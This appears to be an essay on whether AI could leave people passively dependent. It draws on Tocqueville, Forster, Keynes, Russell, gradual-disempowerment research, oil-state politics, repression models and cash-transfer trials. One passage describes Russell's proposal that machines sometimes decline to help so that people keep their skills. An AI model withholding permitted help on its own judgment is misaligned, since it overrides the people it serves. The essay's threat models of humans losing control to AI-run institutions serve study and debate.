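# Passive dependence in a society run by AI, and what keeps people taking part in shared work

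## What a caretaker structure is and where the worry comes from

A caretaker structure is an arrangement in which machines produce and allocate most goods, most people receive those goods without contributing, and those people cannot in practice change the arrangement or leave it. No country is organized this way, but some writers on artificial intelligence fear this outcome, as novelists and political theorists did well before there were computers. They fear that machines will feed, house and entertain a population that can no longer run its own affairs. These people would be passively dependent, meaning that they would rely on a provider while losing the ability, habit or power to act without it.

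All three conditions must hold. A town with fully automated factories and warehouses does not qualify if its residents still teach, nurse and govern. Contribution includes unpaid effort as well as jobs, so a society without employment would not qualify either if people still raised children, ran clubs and wrote software for each other. The last condition includes the words "in practice" because people may have formal rights that they cannot use to change anything. A constitution may give everyone a vote on how the machines run, but the vote changes nothing if nobody understands the machines well enough to propose an alternative. Similarly, a right to leave makes no difference if every destination depends on the same machines.

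Retirement shows why that last condition matters so much. A pensioner receives without producing, and machines could make everything she consumes. She can still vote to change the pension law, take the fund to court, move in with her daughter or go back to work. If a whole population lived this way and kept those powers, people would have leisure and remain in charge, which many readers would call a success. It is harder to say whether this would last, because people who stop practising may lose the competence they need to vote, sue or go back to work.

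### Three different losses

Descriptions of this future often treat several different losses as one. People may lose ability, so that they no longer know how to do something. They may lose motivation, so that they could do it but have stopped trying or caring. Or they may lose power, so that they know how and want to, but nothing they do changes the outcome. A surgeon, for example, might stop operating because her skills faded after years of watching a robot, because she no longer sees the point, or because the hospital no longer allows it. Retraining would help only in the first case, and restoring her permission to operate would help only in the third.

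*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, gives each loss its own heading. It defines enfeeblement as the gradual erosion of human capabilities through overdependence on AI. It calls loss of purpose "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for what makes life worth living. In this scenario, people are safe and comfortable, but AI does everything they cared about better than they can. The chapter covers economic disempowerment under mass unemployment, where people who can no longer earn also lose political influence. This is one route to what other writers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces them in many small steps.

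Even so, a single heading can cover different kinds of loss. Grey and Segerie's account of enfeeblement includes fading mental skills, withdrawal from human company, and automated decisions on loans or hiring that people cannot appeal. The last is a loss of power, which would affect people just as much if they kept all their skills. Evidence for one loss is easily mistaken for evidence of another. For example, a study showing that people forget how to navigate is not evidence about whether they could vote to remove the navigation system.

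The losses can also reinforce each other. People who don't know enough to judge a system are unlikely to be able to control it, and without control they have less reason to learn about it. The older writers disagreed sharply about where this cycle would start and whether it would stop.

### From Tocqueville to Keynes

Alexis de Tocqueville described an early and unusually complete version of this worry, without machines, in the 1840 volume of *Democracy In America*. He expected despotism in democratic nations to come from guardians rather than the tyrants of the ancient world. He pictured people absorbed in small private pleasures, each a stranger to the rest. Above them stood a guardian, "an immense and tutelary power", that would secure their comforts, manage their main concerns and settle their inheritances. It would resemble a parent, he observed, except that it would keep people in perpetual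 childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood.

Tocqueville also explained how this dependence develops. The guardian rarely forces anyone to act, but its small, uniform rules constantly hold people back. People find less use for their own judgment, exercise it less often, and eventually lose the ability. He thought freedom less necessary in great matters than in little ones, because occasional obedience on a large question leaves most of life untouched, while subjection in minor affairs comes up every day and wears down the will. He expected that elections would not repair the damage. Citizens would leave their dependence just long enough to pick a master and then go back to it, and having given up the habit of self-government, they would pick badly. In the terms above, citizens lose motivation and ability first, and then power, even though the constitution never changes.

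He offered no measurements, and his claim that people who stop using their judgment in small matters lose it in large ones might be false. He also doubted that such a regime could last, so a caretaker structure that ran for centuries would have surprised him. He called a constitution that was republican at the top and monarchical everywhere else "a short-lived monster", and expected the nation either to build freer institutions or to submit to a single master.

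In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) replaced the guardian with an actual machine. He called the story "a counterblast to one of the heavens of H.G.Wells", a description quoted on NYU's commentary page, *The Machine Stops*. People live underground, each alone in a hexagonal room, where buttons summon food, clothing, music, baths and a bed. Beds are the same size all over the world, because other sizes would require vast alterations to the Machine. Vashti, the main character, gives ten-minute lectures to listeners she never meets. When her music develops a fault, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which tells her that the Central Committee accepts no personal complaints and that her complaint will be forwarded in turn. People need a permit and a respirator to leave the city, and the authorities later abolish respirators. The penalty for serious offences is Homelessness,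 which means death by exposure on the surface.

So the story meets all three conditions, and it also shows the three losses separately, perhaps more clearly than Forster intended. Early on, Vashti can legally visit the surface but has no wish to. Her son Kuno does want to, and he rebuilds the ability by pacing railway platforms and exercising his arms until he can climb an old ventilation shaft. He gets out, but the Mending Apparatus drags him back, so he has recovered motivation and ability without becoming any freer. The loss of ability is collective as well as bodily, because each worker knows only a portion of the directions the builders left and nobody understands the whole. When the Machine begins to fail, people complain about the stinking bath water, then get used to it.

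No villain runs the society in Forster's "The Machine Stops". The narrator says that the Central Committee merely announced developments that some pressure from no particular source had already produced. But the story's argument depends on the breakdown. Its people die because the Machine stops, and a reader could answer that the engineers should have built a better one. Tocqueville's complaint would apply even to a guardian that never failed.

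The economist John Maynard Keynes took up the comfortable version in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in progressive countries would rise between four and eight times, and that the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over. That would leave what he called mankind's "permanent problem", how to use freedom from economic cares "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He viewed this prospect with some dread and asked whether to expect a general "nervous breakdown". As evidence, he cited people with an independent income and no duties or ties, most of whom he thought had failed disastrously at the task. He saw the same distress in well-off wives whom money had relieved of their traditional occupations.

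That is one man's impression of a small and unusual class of people, some of whom had also lost any say over their own lives. But the essay is useful for what it leaves out, because Keynes worried only about motivation. He assumed that people would stay competent and that "we" would decide how to share the remaining work, perhaps in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, which he thought was enough to satisfy the old need to be busy. He was sure that, with more experience, people would plan their lives better than the rich had. His grandchildren still do a little work, so they are not quite pure recipients. Without that work, he is describing leisure under good conditions, with boredom as the main danger.

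### Enfeeblement and care

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, brought the worry into the study of AI under the name enfeeblement. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he compared future people to "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he estimated that humanity has spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent. He said people did this because everything would otherwise have fallen apart, and that grades, honours and Nobel prizes grew up around that need. Without that need, he argued, the culture of learning might decay very quickly, and scientific curiosity will not save it, since that curiosity took thousands of years of culture to produce. He called Forster's story a good exploration of the result, and ranked a human race without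 purpose alongside nuclear war and climate change as a disaster.

Russell's remedy is partly cultural and partly a matter of design. He wants machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. Because people would prefer, in the long run, to keep their abilities, such a machine would sometimes decline to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. This addresses the loss of ability but does less about the loss of power, because the machine still decides when to help. The arrangement resembles the guardian Tocqueville described, although Russell's machine would at least aim to help people become more independent.

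In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), Brian Christian, who writes about the human side of computing, examines the parental comparison more closely. He reads Forster's Machine and the automated house in Ray Bradbury's 1950 story "The Veldt" as examples of bad care. He argues that real care has to empower people to look after each other and eventually to need no care, and the Machine does neither. In Bradbury's story, a father removes an automatic picture painter so that his son will learn to paint, but the boy replies that he doesn't want to do anything but look and listen and smell. Christian contrasts this with the common hope that people whom AI frees from errands will turn to the arts. The story illustrates his point well but isn't evidence for it, since Bradbury could have written a boy who chose to paint.

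The essay's harder question is when a carer should refuse. Engineers increasingly train AI systems to infer what people want from what they do or which of two answers they prefer. A system that learned a compulsive gambler's wants this way would help him gamble. Christian lists several grounds on which a machine might refuse, namely the preferences of the wider community, the gratitude of the person's future self, the person's own higher purposes, or some objective idea of well-being, but he does not choose between them. He also grants that care near the end of life cannot aim at independence as care of a child does, though it can still prepare people for an experience of their own. A society made up entirely of people receiving care would have to decide which of these two kinds of care its own resembled.

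Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks that Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. Knowledge can go and people may still be engaged with the world. The deeper danger, for B. Scot Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley and the Topos Institute, is that people lose the capacity to care about anything, and he treats caring as a set of skills that need practice. He describes four:

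- receptivity, or letting something unplanned strike one as important
- articulation, which turns a vague sense that something is off into words that others can act on
- commitment under uncertainty, staking oneself on a person or project without guarantees
- coordination, the everyday business of requesting, promising, checking and repairing when a promise fails

When an AI system drafts the complaint, recommends the safest option and handles the scheduling, it removes people's chances to practise all of these skills. If Rousse is right, motivation is less separate from ability than the three surgeons suggested, because wanting to take part would itself be something people learn and can forget. His argument is conceptual, and he offers no data on whether, or how fast, the skills of caring weaken when software takes over these tasks.

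The same unease is now common among people who write about technology for a living. *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience* (Day, Jackson and Cascio) is a chapter of expert essays whose contributors mostly expect people to hand over decisions because it is easy. Rosalie Day predicts "a despondent shrug". Maggie Jackson already sees some resistance, for example in universities that are returning to oral and handwritten exams. These opinions show that the worry has spread, but not whether it is correct.

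### Is a kind master still a master?

Suppose none of the psychological fears come true. The machines provide plenty, people stay mentally sharp and cheerful, and the only thing they lack is a way to change the arrangement. Has anything gone wrong?

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which has nothing to do with the American party, answer yes. Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, whether or not he uses it. On the more familiar view, a person is free as long as nobody interferes with her. Pettit finds this absurd because it would make a slave free if his master never gave an order. The slave of a kind master eats well, but only by permission, and he has to watch the master's mood. Recipients in a caretaker structure would be in the same position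 if whoever controlled the machines could cut or redirect supplies and answer to nobody for it. Generosity would make them more comfortable, but on Pettit's definition they would still be unfree. Tocqueville came close to this view when he wrote that the character of the ruler mattered less to him than "the fact of extorted obedience".

An obvious reply is that most people in modern cities already depend on a water utility without feeling that they have a master. Hardly any of them could purify their own drinking water, most could not explain how the utility does it, and they would be in serious trouble within days if it stopped. Dependence of this kind is ordinary, and some philosophers regard it as part of being human. Boyd's *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, starts from the premise that humans are "rational and dependent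 animals" who achieve autonomy through their relations with others. If so, depending on AI for food and housing would not by itself make a future society a degraded one.

The reply works against anyone who thinks dependence is itself the harm, but not against Pettit, who would say that the water customer is free because the utility cannot do as it likes. Regulators cap its prices, courts hear claims against it, newspapers report its spills, and voters can replace the officials who oversee it. Tocqueville conceded something similar. He thought an elected or closely watched ruler may oppress people more than an unaccountable one but always degrades them less, and he looked to a free press, the courts and associations of citizens for protection. The disagreement is then about whether such checks would survive. The checks on a water company work because engineers could run the plant for someone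 else, reporters can read a test result, and the company needs its customers' payments. Under a caretaker structure, the regulator might still exist without any of the conditions that make it effective.

Pettit holds that only an agent, meaning a person or an organised group, can dominate people, and that a system cannot. A company or government that owned the machines would count as an agent. Forster's Machine may not, because its builders are long dead and its committees only pass on complaints. Its inhabitants are still stuck, which is a reason to define a caretaker structure by whether people can change it or leave, and to treat who dominates them as a separate question.

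### How far AI has taken over work

By late 2026, AI is widely used at work, and the most detailed American figures show no sign that it has displaced workers across the economy. They come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month in the records of the payroll company ADP. The paper puts the share of US workers who use AI at close to half. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the sample as a whole and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

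Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment over the same period fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer beginners, while the number of people leaving has changed little. The declines are concentrated in occupations where AI performs tasks instead of helping people perform them.

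It is uncertain how much of this AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, according to an overview from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

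Neither country is close to a caretaker structure. Most adults still contribute, and firms and governments still need them to. The early trouble is in entry-level hiring, and a person whom nobody hires at 23 may never gain the skills that an experienced worker has at 40. But no dataset, including payroll records, can show how a whole population would behave after decades of receiving without contributing.

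The risk therefore has to be judged by analogy with people who already live with part of the arrangement: pilots whose aircraft mostly fly themselves, families who receive cash with no conditions, the long-term unemployed, residents of nursing homes, and claimants whose benefits an algorithm decides. Each case resembles the feared society in one respect and differs in others. An unemployed man, for example, loses his wage, routine and standing at once, while his neighbours still go to work. In a caretaker structure he would keep his income, and his neighbours would be at home too. That might spare him the shame, but it might also mean that nobody he knew remembered how to do anything other than stay at home.

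## How people lose leverage when their work is not needed

Leverage is the power to get better terms from someone who would lose something if you withdrew. A nurse has it when the ward cannot open without her. Most people have had a little leverage over governments and employers, who needed their taxes, labour and, in wartime, military service. One argument for expecting a caretaker structure is that AI will end this need. Institutions would then gradually stop serving people, without anyone deciding that they should.

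*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the argument its usual name and applied it to the economy, the state and culture together. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, focuses on money and incentives and compares AI with oil.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Economies and governments often give people roughly what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy explain less of this than they seem to. A government that wants revenue also has to keep its workforce healthy and literate, whatever it thinks of the workers. A firm has to make things people like, and people can pay for them mainly because other firms pay them to work. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, so most transactions involve people as both workers and buyers. This unplanned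 pressure on governments and firms is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers to turn up for work, and those officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI weakens the state's dependence on people. If machines generate most of the income, they also generate most of the tax revenue. If machines do the policing, no officer can refuse an order, and good enough surveillance could let the state stop a protest before it forms. Software that drafts and interprets the law would also replace the officials who now use their discretion to soften a bad rule.

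This can happen without anyone planning it. A company automates because its competitors do, a ministry because it is cheaper, and an army because it fears falling behind. Existing law also encourages automation, since employers must pay social contributions and follow safety rules for people but not for programs. If a job looks likely to disappear, students stop training for it and firms stop teaching it, so firms need the machine sooner. The fall in hiring of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI is consistent with the early stages of this process, though it could have other causes.

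Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to live. In the relative form, which is close to a caretaker structure, people stay comfortable and may be richer than now, but they lose their say over where the economy and the state are going.

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. In their account, powerful actors care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can affect who stays in power. Silicon Valley firms did their programmers' laundry because programmers were scarce. A state builds schools because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Labour-replacing AI removes this return on investing in people. It is more like an oil field than a steam engine because it takes enormous capital, a few actors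 control it, and it pays them whether or not the public is productive. If government accounts begin to resemble those of oil states, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse has begun. For comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022.

Drago and Laine's argument about schools is weaker than it looks. A common reply to it is that parents will always want human teachers. They answer that the demand will exist but nobody will have an incentive to fund the schools. By that reasoning, rich countries should not be paying for pensions or dementia care, because the recipients will never return the money in tax. These countries spend heavily on both, in large part because old people and their children vote. Voting is part of the other reason Drago and Laine give for caring about people, so the argument depends on whether political power can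 survive once the economic need has gone.

### What a strike costs

A strike in a hypothetical country illustrates the loss of leverage. The country taxes all income at 30%, and half its workers strike. Assuming the machines and their owners still earn as much as before, the state loses only the tax on the strikers' wages.

| | Total output | Labour earns | State revenue | Revenue lost in the strike | Share of revenue lost |
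|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pattern | 100 | 60 | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Labour's income collapses | 100 | 10 | 30 | 1.5 | 5% |
| The economy grows, wages stay put | 600 | 60 | 180 | 9 | 5% |

A government has to negotiate if a strike takes away 30% of its revenue, but it can wait if the loss is only 5%. Workers in the last row are paid as well as those in the first, yet their strike matters as little as if their wages had collapsed, because the rest of the economy has grown while their pay has not.

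Rising pay is poor evidence that people are keeping their leverage. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation in the United States would raise average wages while lowering labour's share of income. The paper cites official figures in which that share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Kulveit and colleagues use a different series, which has stayed near 60% for over a century, so how much leverage American workers have already lost by this measure depends on which series is used.

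Labour's share of national income is only a rough guide to workers' leverage. When workers walk out today, the machines they operate usually stop too, so the real loss in the first row would be well above 9. Leverage depends more on what workers can shut down. A few hundred technicians who could shut down a power grid would have enormous leverage despite earning a tiny fraction of national income, while millions of shop assistants might have none. The state might lose nothing if AI could take over the strikers' jobs the same afternoon.

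Many economists would object that human labour may never become worthless. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires one, because her own hours are worth more in court. Similarly, people could still earn money even if AI did every task better, provided that computing power stayed scarce and had more valuable uses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a related doubt about gradual scenarios, which it says all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

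These doubts about timing and the extreme case are reasonable, but they are weaker against the last row of the table, where labour keeps all its value and still loses its leverage. Good news about pay doesn't settle the matter yet either. Kulveit and colleagues draw a simplified trajectory, based on other economists' simulations, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. An economist who looked only at the early years could not distinguish this path from one that turns out well.

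People can also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for patterns of disempowerment in real-world use of language models, describes teams of humans and AI whose output drifts away from what people working alone would have valued. If these teams are more efficient, they win the contracts, and the loss of influence would not show up in employment statistics.

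### How the economy, the state and culture push each other along

The natural response is to use one institution to fix another. The state can tax AI companies if markets stop paying people, and an angry public can change the state if it stops responding to them.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence runs both ways through these channels. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape regulation and public attitudes to smoking. An AI company that replaces workers earns more, and it can spend some of that money lobbying for looser rules and persuading the public that automation is good for them. Looser rules then let it replace more workers. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival country may loosen the rules without much lobbying.

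Their most important point for a caretaker structure concerns redistribution. If the state taxes the AI companies and sends everyone a comfortable income, the government no longer depends on what citizens earn. Citizens depend on what the government sends, which gives the government leverage over them. The policy provides people with money but makes them rely more on an institution that has less and less reason to listen to them. The payment isn't necessarily a mistake, because without it people who have no work would be poorer and no more powerful. But the terms of the payment, and who can change them, matter as much as the amount.

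Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture, borrowing a view from the study of cultural evolution in which ideas and customs compete to spread from person to person. Customs that ruined their followers tended to die out, because communities that kept them failed or lost out to their neighbours. That limit weakens if machines can write, recommend and pass on material without people. AI companions may also win people over by being more patient than human friends. Human culture need not disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future with that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists produce remarkable work but have little influence over the states they live in.

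*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. In this account, distorted values lead to bad politics, bad politics leads to weak economic regulation, and weak regulation speeds the adoption of AI, which distorts values further. The paper cites social media feeds as proof that this is already happening. Feeds do show that software can select what millions of people see, but that is only one step in the process, and nobody has measured the others.

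*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates the whole feedback loop. In the simulation, human capacity to govern falls past recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These numbers are weak evidence because they come from equations the author chose, not from observations of any government.

### Votes, revolts and the price of repression

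People keep their vote when their wages fall. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends a plan for corporations that AI would run and people would own, and answers the worry about disempowerment by arguing that humans will still have the vote and can regulate AI. A formal model in Jacobs and Zamparelli's *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* supports the idea that votes would make a difference. It treats automation as a political choice, and households that live on wages want less of it than households that live on capital. When wealth is more concentrated than labour, a system of one person, one vote leads to less automation than the market would, while a system of one dollar, one vote may lead to too much. Greater concentration of wealth widens the gap.

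That model takes the voting system as given, an assumption the pessimists doubt. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that parties, courts and civil society protect democracy only while the underlying distribution of power supports them. Advanced AI could strengthen governments and elites while making them less dependent on everyone else.

History gives some support to each side. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) describes elites as redistributing just enough to prevent a revolution. They can break their promises once the threat has passed, so people hold out for something harder to take back, such as the vote or a constitutional right. The paper cites Aidt and Jensen, who found that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 tracked signs of revolutionary threat. People won the vote through leverage, but it was meant to outlast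 the moment of leverage, and in many countries it has done so for a century. Throughout that century, though, governments still needed workers, taxpayers and often conscripts, so the historical record doesn't show how the vote would fare if governments no longer needed them.

The most developed model of what might happen is by Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*. Its workers do not strike. They can only revolt, and a revolt succeeds if enough of them join. In the basic version, the chance that the regime survives is

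(1/β) × (labour's share of income ÷ capital's share),

where β measures how rewarding a successful revolt would be. Take β as 3, purely for illustration. When labour earns 60 out of 100, the regime has an even chance of surviving. When labour earns 10, the chance is under 4%. Automation thus makes a revolt more dangerous even as it makes a strike less so. Workers have less pay to lose, and there is more capital to seize.

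In the model, a state that represents the owners has to respond to the threat of revolt, and it has two main ways to do so while continuing to automate. It can tax the owners to provide public goods that workers would lose by rebelling, or it can pay for repression. Providing public goods costs more as automation advances, while repression costs a fixed fraction of output. As capital accumulates, repression therefore becomes better for the owners, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. This result holds even when firms invent new work for people.

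In one of the paper's numerical examples, repression uses up 65% of output and fails one time in twenty. The state shares at first, then represses once the capital stock is large enough. Acemoglu and colleagues also start the model from a democracy and ask when owners would support a coup. With the same figures and a very large capital stock, their formula implies that owners gain from a coup only if the democracy can tax more than about 67% of income. If AI surveillance cut the cost of repression to 30% of output, the threshold would fall to about 34%, which is within the range of taxes that rich democracies already collect.

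This is a serious argument against assuming that voting rights will survive without protection, but the model simplifies heavily. It assumes that workers own no capital, owners act as a single bloc, and officers join the coup without hesitation. Real governments have responded to similar pressure in very different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico responded with repression when miners feared displacement, whereas American authorities found new ways to compensate miners in the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. Broad ownership of AI would also weaken the conflict between workers and owners on which the model depends.

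### The evidence from oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work. It is the closest thing to a government that no longer needs its citizens, and both founding works rely on this example.

Political scientists disagree about how oil affects politics. Michael Ross's "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), which shaped the debate, found that, in 113 states between 1971 and 1997, those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested three reasons: low taxes and generous spending weaken demands for accountability, oil money pays for security forces, and growth from oil does not draw people into the education and skilled jobs that help them organise. Each reason has a counterpart in a society that depends on AI.

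Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding that oil makes countries more authoritarian in 2011. Oil exporters may have been autocratic for reasons older than the oil, in which case comparing them with other countries would wrongly attribute the effects of their earlier history to oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with some data going back to 1800. They generally did not find that countries became more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and some results suggested the opposite. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and began to keep the profits. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the money, and a country whose AI profits went to private firms might behave differently from one whose government received them.

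The phrase "resource curse" also refers to the economic claim that drilling crowds out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, rejects this claim for the United States and cites Norway, Australia and Chile. This economic question has little bearing on people's leverage, since a country could keep its manufacturing and still stop holding elections.

Even among autocracies, the results vary widely. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and one man had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the figure for infants was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt, as Oman's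 had reason to. That fits the theory of leverage better than a simple resource curse. Drago and Laine take little comfort from it, because a ruler who shares out of fear can go back to repression, and they expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove the fear.

Norway is the standard counterexample to the claim that oil wealth harms democracy. It has a sovereign wealth fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 a person, and remains one of the best-governed countries in the world. But it was a stable democracy with honest officials and a working press long before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic escaped the harm. If AI has a similar effect, today's democracies are more likely to escape it than most other countries.

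A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* complained that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove anything. Drago and Laine answered with older scholarship on how a state's sources of revenue shape it. One example is nineteenth-century Peru, which lived on guano exports, treated the income as permanent, abolished other taxes, and never built an administration that had much contact with its own people. The example is good, but the complaint stands. By Drago and Laine's own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and the Congo about a third from mining, yet the two countries have turned out very differently.

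Those figures also limit how much Norway's example supports the optimists. If 30% of revenue comes from oil, most comes from elsewhere, and the government still needs Norwegians to work. Norway handled its windfall well while its government had all the ordinary reasons to serve its people, and no democracy has yet been tested without those reasons.

### Public jobs in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies are a closer example of a state supporting its population. They provided for citizens mostly through jobs, not cash. According to the review by Chan, Bales and colleagues in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their national workforce in the public sector in 2001, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. Migrants without political rights did much of the remaining work, so production depended less on citizens than their employment figures suggest.

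Many people liked the arrangement. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied than private ones, which researchers put down to security, better pay and a lighter workload. Young citizens often preferred to stay unemployed and wait for a government post. In economists' terms, they had a high reservation wage, the lowest pay at which a person will accept a job. This gives applicants leverage with private employers because they can refuse a job, but only for as long as the state keeps offering posts.

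After the price of oil collapsed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private firms, but citizens would accept only high wages and too few had the skills those firms wanted. Governments also cut subsidies on necessities. When the public objected, Chan and colleagues report, the authorities frequently restricted civic space and increased repression. The theory predicts roughly this sequence of provision, dependence, cuts, protest and crackdown. But these monarchies had little tolerance for opposition before the oil money ran short, and some would probably have cracked down on a tax protest too. The episode shows how dependent citizens fare when an unaccountable provider cuts support, but it is weaker evidence that dependence made the provider unaccountable.

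### Dependence within a marriage

Evidence from households is in some ways cleaner, because researchers can compare people who live under the same government. A spouse with no income of her own relies on a provider who may be generous, and her position depends partly on what would happen if she left. One study in the review by Chan and colleagues found that women with jobs were more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but that jobs did not make satisfied wives any more likely to divorce. Having their own income seems to help women leave if they already want to. The same study found no comparable effect of a wife's job on whether her husband left.

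The financial cost of leaving a partner is clearest in late divorce. Among Americans who divorced after 50, women's standard of living fell by 45% on average and men's by 21%. Many of these women had jobs when they divorced, but they had given up years of paid work to raise children, and their pay and savings never caught up. Their earning ability and leverage had both declined while the arrangement was working and neither partner had much reason to check. However, the averages cover all women who divorced late, so they do not separate the effect of dependence from the effect of women's generally lower pay.

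Dependent people can be content. In research on mothers, well-being was higher when what a woman was doing matched what she wanted. Those who stayed at home but wished to work fared worst, behind even those who worked only for the money and would have preferred to be at home. A contented dependent spouse may have little leverage for thirty years and never notice, so happiness surveys are the wrong way to detect a loss of leverage.

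Dependence is also milder in a marriage than in a caretaker structure. Husbands usually care about their wives for reasons other than income, while a government or a company has no equivalent affection for the people who depend on it. A wife who leaves can turn to employers, relatives and courts outside the marriage, but people in a caretaker structure have no outside help they can reach.

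## What people do when income no longer depends on work

Keynes feared that people who no longer need to earn will stop doing much at all. This is a separate problem from losing leverage, which can happen to people who depend on a provider even if they stay busy. Governments and charities have tested mild versions of this situation many times by giving people money without requiring them to work and recording what they do. In most of these experiments, recipients work a little less or about as much as before. How they use the freed time varies much more.

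### Two reasons to work less

The income effect is the change in how much people work because they have more unearned money. An hour of work pays the same as before, but someone who can already cover the rent needs the pay less, so an hour off becomes more attractive. By contrast, if a benefit shrinks as earnings rise, each hour of work pays less.

A woman who earns 20 an hour, works 100 hours a month and pays no tax has an income of 2,000 a month. An unconditional payment of 1,000 a month would raise that to 3,000 if she kept working the same hours. In the largest recent American trial, each dollar of cash lowered the recipient's income from other sources by about 16 cents. If she reacted the same way, she would earn 160 less a month, equal to eight hours' work, and end up with 2,840.

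Now suppose the 1,000 is means-tested. The state might reduce the payment by half of what she earns, or by the full amount, until it is gone.

| Hours worked | Earnings | Income if the payment is unconditional | Income if it falls by half of earnings | Income if it falls by all of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

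With the unconditional payment, cutting her hours from 100 to 50 costs her 1,000. If the payment falls by half of earnings, the same cut costs her only 500. In the last column, the first 50 hours add nothing to her total income, so she would work them only if she liked the job or expected it to lead somewhere. Real benefits can be reduced this sharply. The organisers of a German basic income pilot excluded people on long-term unemployment benefit because the state could have cut that benefit by up to the full amount of the new payment, according to *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025).

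A tax on earnings that funds an unconditional payment can have the same effect as withdrawing the payment as people earn more. If a 50% tax on earnings funded the 1,000, the woman would have 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 depending on her hours, the same as if the payment fell by half of what she earned. The trials avoid this because outside donors usually fund them. A society that taxed machines instead of wages would also avoid it, so in this one respect the trials are closer to a caretaker structure than to any existing welfare state.

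### How much less people worked

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied the American trial, usually called OpenResearch after the research group. The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago, most of them on low incomes. A random 1,000 received $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Recipients kept the money however much they earned. The $1,000 payments added about 40% to an average household income of $29,900.

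In the January 2026 revision of the paper, recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group. They worked one to two hours less a week, and their own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut back by about as much, so the household lost 28 cents of other income for each dollar it received. The drop in work came mostly from people leaving their main job or taking longer to find one, rather than from people giving up a second job. The average spell without work lasted 0.8 months longer, on a base of 7.8 months.

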